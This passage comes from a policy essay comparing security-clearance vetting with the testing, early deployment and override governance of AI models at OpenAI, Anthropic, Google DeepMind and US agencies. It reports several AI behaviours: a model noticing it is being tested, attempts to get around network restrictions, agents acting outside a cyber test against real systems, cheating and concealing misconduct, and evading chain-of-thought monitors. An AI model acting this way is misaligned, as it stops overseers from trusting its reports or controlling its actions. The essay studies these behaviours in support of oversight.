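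### How a model differs from a person

A tester can test a model in ways that no investigator could test Doyle. The tester can put the same model in the same situation 10,000 times, then change one detail and repeat the test. Anthropic and METR also examined versions with safeguards removed, to see what the model could do if somebody got past them. The developer can also review much of a model's past. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour during training and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes.

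Testers share one problem with vetting officers, which is that the subject may know it is being watched. By reading Mythos Preview's internal activity, Anthropic found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of records from its main set of behavioural tests. Vetting officers can draw on a person's debts and former colleagues for evidence from years when she was not thinking about vetting, but a new model has no comparable history apart from its training.

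An embassy that revokes a translator's interim clearance cannot erase what the translator has read, but a developer can switch off a model it hosts and delete the notes the model made. Publishing a model's weights can hardly be an interim step, because anyone may copy them and keep running the model whatever later tests show. A developer that wants early experience should therefore first offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights, if at all, once testing is finished.

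The greatest difference is probably the number of copies. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, 890 received interim access and 8 of those, or 0.9 per cent, were unsuitable. Suppose an agency instead runs 890 copies of one model, and the model has a 0.9 per cent chance of having a serious fault that its early tests missed.

| | 890 people | 890 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number unsuitable | 8 | 8 |
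| Most likely result | About 8 unsuitable | None unsuitable |
| Chance that all are unsuitable | Practically zero | 0.9 per cent |

An agency that relied on copies of one AI system would have the same amount of trouble on average, but it would usually have none and occasionally have it everywhere. A good record in one office would also be little evidence of safety in general, because every office would be relying on the same untested assumption.

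Copies can also work together, which weakens limits on scope. At OpenAI, agents with separate tasks shared discoveries, divided up work and adopted one another's goals, although they sometimes interfered with each other. If one copy can read the sanctions files and another can send email, together they may be able to email the files' contents, a power the unit deliberately withheld from both.

Testing an AI system can itself do harm, whereas interviewing a clearance applicant's neighbour rarely does. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have an attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside the task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it stopped its riskiest tests, tightened its controls, and could resume most of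 its work by 1 October. A developer therefore cannot simply promise to finish testing before giving a system access, because a realistic test of a dangerous ability already gives it access.

### When does an evaluation count as complete?

A vetting case ends when an officer fills in a form. AI evaluation has no agreed end point, and deciding when testing is finished gets harder as models improve. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. Anthropic also discovered some mistakes in its evaluation late in the process.

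The AI Security Institute has suggested testing a system at intervals throughout its life, for example when it outperforms the previous best model, gains a new tool or becomes easier for others to enhance. This is more like the continuous vetting of clearance holders than a single investigation, and it makes good sense for a system whose abilities can change after release. But if evaluation never ends, a developer can excuse almost any early release by saying that testing will continue.

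A workable answer is to decide separately for each use when testing is complete. The sanctions unit can let its agent summarise closed files before it knows everything about the agent. But before the work starts, the unit needs to write a list of the results it must have before the agent may send a notice to a bank. Writing the list early prevents someone from deciding afterwards that whichever tests were finished were the important ones.

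Longer and deeper access would help to complete such a list. On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Four months is far longer than the week outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the extra time is of limited use if testers can't see what they came to examine. OpenAI had at least agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

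### What early use reveals

The best argument for early use is that it finds faults that tests miss. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour because its staff were using the model for real work under monitoring. If Anthropic had kept the model in the laboratory for another month, it might have known less about the model when releasing it to partners. OpenAI likewise based its public monitoring of Astra on its experience using the model internally. Real work also produces better tests. OpenAI tested Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

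Waiting until testing is finished can also do harm. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar tool, and further testing would have left those flaws open for longer.

This argument is stronger for models than for people. Letting a suspected spy read secrets is a poor way to find out whether he is one, because a real spy will behave well until he can gain by doing otherwise. Current models, however, have mostly misbehaved visibly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing misconduct, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse.

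METR qualified the argument by warning that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to escape detection. Astra closely fits that description. OpenAI reported fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol, but also found that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and Astra may just be better behaved. Still, an uneventful month of internal use is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for Sol, and it would be almost no evidence for a model that could reliably fool its monitors.

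Early use is easiest to defend when a mistake would be visible and reversible. An official in the sanctions unit could check every notice the agent drafts and record each error, and the outside testers could use those records to look for faults their tests had missed. If the agent froze accounts by itself, the unit would learn of its errors from people who had already lost access to their money.

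## Deciding who may overrule an AI system's evaluators

Suppose the outside testers, after their month's work, advise the sanctions unit not to let its agent send notices to banks, but the head of the unit wants to go ahead. The Treasury vets Doyle against a standard it did not write and cannot change, but the developer of an AI system usually writes the rule on who decides, appoints the people who give the advice, and can amend the rule later.

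A sound override of a vetting recommendation has a named decision-maker, a written reason, conditions, an end date and some outside review. The same five elements are a fair test of the safety policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the US government's rules for AI.

### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the protections against misuse and misbehaviour, and the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the protections inadequate and propose changes.

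The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without its participation. Under the framework's explicit terms, the group cannot "filibuster". The group's members are therefore in much the same position as Tricia Newbold, whose superiors could overrule her and later took her off reviewing files.

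The board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from him. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. This gives the board a good reason to reverse a profitable but reckless release. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the board when the chief executive rejects the group's advice.

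OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group's objections, and Newbold's complaint about Carl Kline was that he left such objections unanswered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, partly fills this gap. It commits OpenAI to documenting why it finds a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the sanctions unit's agent, one such condition might be gaining the ability to send email. However, this second framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released, and only some internal uses.

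It has also become less clear who speaks for the evaluators. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that senior people in the teams that ship products now make the judgement, and that OpenAI has not named them. OpenAI disputes the report. If it is accurate, the company has weakened the separation between testing and selling at a stage before any advice reaches the chief executive.

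### When a model reached the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, pointed out that the company had not yet said how it would respond to that level.

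OpenAI did not update its framework in time. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and on 1 September it confirmed this in its *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023. OpenAI therefore had to improvise rules for its most dangerous model when it most wanted to use the model.

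The improvised rules were fairly strict. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated that model.

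Under one of OpenAI's new rules, if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were expected to prove that it was unsafe. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who may restart the work after a pause, though that person could undo the protection.

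### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model.

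They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision only after it is made, but they must approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

Anthropic's rules on written reasons are the strongest of the three companies'. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and where the company has departed from the safeguards it described last time. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance did, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive. Staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not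 whether it made good decisions, a limit close to the one *Egan* set for American courts.

The timing is weaker because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it starts using a much riskier model internally, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish an analysis, and by then its staff may depend on the model.

Anthropic has to seek outside review of a report only if the public version leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge the risk, and only if the report covers a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a comparable cost or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026 the trust can ask for a review in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may receive the report up to a week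 after the board does, so their objections could easily arrive after the model is in use. Anthropic wants to complete the review before the board and trust consider the report, but has not yet promised to.

### Google DeepMind's launch forum

Google DeepMind gives the decision to a committee, the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, according to Google (2026). If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff must also review a safety case, a detailed argument that they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

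A committee that approves releases has more power than one that only gives advice. The forum has this greater power, as UKSV does over the British departments that must follow its findings. But outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible for an approval, or whether a senior executive can reverse a refusal.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a section on governance. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. It also credits the update with better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, so revisions do not always loosen a developer's policies.

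### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. But under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means until those safeguards were ready.

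On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise. It now lists the safeguards that the whole industry would need and, separately, what it will do by itself. It promises to delay a highly capable model only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are containing the danger but has not yet matched them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause at other times.

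Anthropic's reason was that one developer cannot control the total risk. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Two weeks before the change, it had also written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its old thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

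GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, credited Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* with honesty about its constraints but warned that rivals might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Other critics complained that Anthropic's employees had presented the old policy as a firm commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including if competitors made no similar promises. Both points can be true, since a company can reserve the right in writing to change a policy while its staff give the impression that it never will.

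OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Experts disagreed about the change, and some praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework at all. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, find that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

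An invented example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. Each of the five can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would leave most of the danger in place, although together they create all of it.

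Anthropic's argument also assumes that the withdrawal makes the others more dangerous, because the careful developer's safety research stops. If that raised the risk from each remaining model to 2.5 per cent, the total would be 9.6 per cent, the same as without the withdrawal. If the risk from each rose only to 2.1 per cent, the total would be 8.1 per cent and the withdrawal would still be worthwhile on safety grounds. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in believing the higher one. Anthropic is therefore right to require approval from its board and trust when it relies on this argument. OpenAI's framework requires a public announcement but no additional approval.

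Developers can also loosen a rule after finding it hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It explained that the short deadline had led to rushed work. That is plausible, and few companies would have disclosed so short a delay. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the models concerned did not warrant it. Both changes may well have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing rules that applied to itself, which an applicant for a clearance cannot do.

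### Waivers in American agencies

American agencies work under a rule written by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president. The rule, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, requires minimum precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. An agent that froze bank accounts would probably count as high-impact, unless it was part of a national security system, which the memorandum does not cover.

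An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these precautions for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and determine in writing that the precaution would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track the waivers and report them to OMB, and can revoke one at any time.

This comes closer to the satellite engineer's one-page record than anything the White House is known to have written about Kushner, but it has three weaknesses. First, the memorandum makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the person who may drop a test has a reason to want the system in use. Second, a waiver has no fixed end date. Third, the critical-operations ground for a waiver becomes easier to meet the longer an agency has relied on a system. If the sanctions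 unit let its agent send notices for six months and then reassigned the staff who used to send them, stopping the agent for a test really would impede the unit's work.

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy lists testing and certification among the barriers to rapid adoption, and sets up an internal procedure for removing such barriers, with the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Congress requires operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production, and the defence department cannot waive that by itself. But much AI software is not part of such a programme, so the department's own rules may be the only ones that require a test.

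Some of those rules are probably obsolete, and soldiers can die because a tool they need is waiting for a certificate. A quick way to drop pointless requirements is worth having. But officials whose job is to remove barriers will hear mostly from the people those barriers delay, and they have little reason to seek out a tester who thinks a particular check is essential. Outsiders cannot see whether these officials give a reason for each waiver, attach conditions to it, or arrange for someone to do the missing test later.

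### The government overrules a developer

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

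On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Anthropic had judged its models fit to release, and the government overruled it, much as a president might revoke the clearance of someone adjudicators had approved. The government may have had good grounds, since it has intelligence about foreign hackers that a company lacks, and it had no product to sell. The developers' own arrangements include no comparable decision-maker.

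The published basis for the withdrawal was the export-control power, which exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. Using that power suggests officials were concerned about who could obtain or use the models, but it is not a finding about what the models could do. It also does not explain the restoration. Anthropic might have added a safeguard, officials might have decided they had been wrong, or the two sides might have made a deal about something else. An outsider cannot judge whether the withdrawal protected anyone without knowing which of these happened.

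Courts would be of limited help. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which judges ordinarily review agency actions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to review, because the company arguably chose to comply. In early November The Information reported that the administration would not release information about its testing framework, so a developer's customers cannot see what standard a model has to meet.

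### The five elements compared

| Arrangement | Named decision-maker | Written reason | Conditions | End or review date | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Yes for released models; less clear for internal use | Safeguards Report | No date, but foreseeable conditions that would end the justification | Optional; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Safeguards listed in the Risk Report | New report every three to six months | Required in narrow cases, or if the trust asks |
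| Google DeepMind | A forum; responsible person not visible | Safety case at critical levels | Not visible | Not visible | Limited |
| M-25-21 waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | Yes | Not required | No fixed end; revocable | Report to OMB |
| Defence department waiver | Internal procedure; responsible person not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Commerce Department | Legal power known; evidence not visible | Not visible | Lasted 19 days; terms not visible | Courts have limited power |

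The developers do better at naming a decision-maker than the White House did with Kushner's clearance, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic could plausibly deny that the chief executive was responsible. They do worst on outside review, which mostly happens when the company wants it or after the decision has been made.

An end date would be the easiest element to add. Anthropic's regular reports come closest to one, but a model stays in use after a new report unless someone decides to withdraw it. A chief executive who overruled his evaluators could let the permission lapse after 30 days unless their objection had been answered by then.
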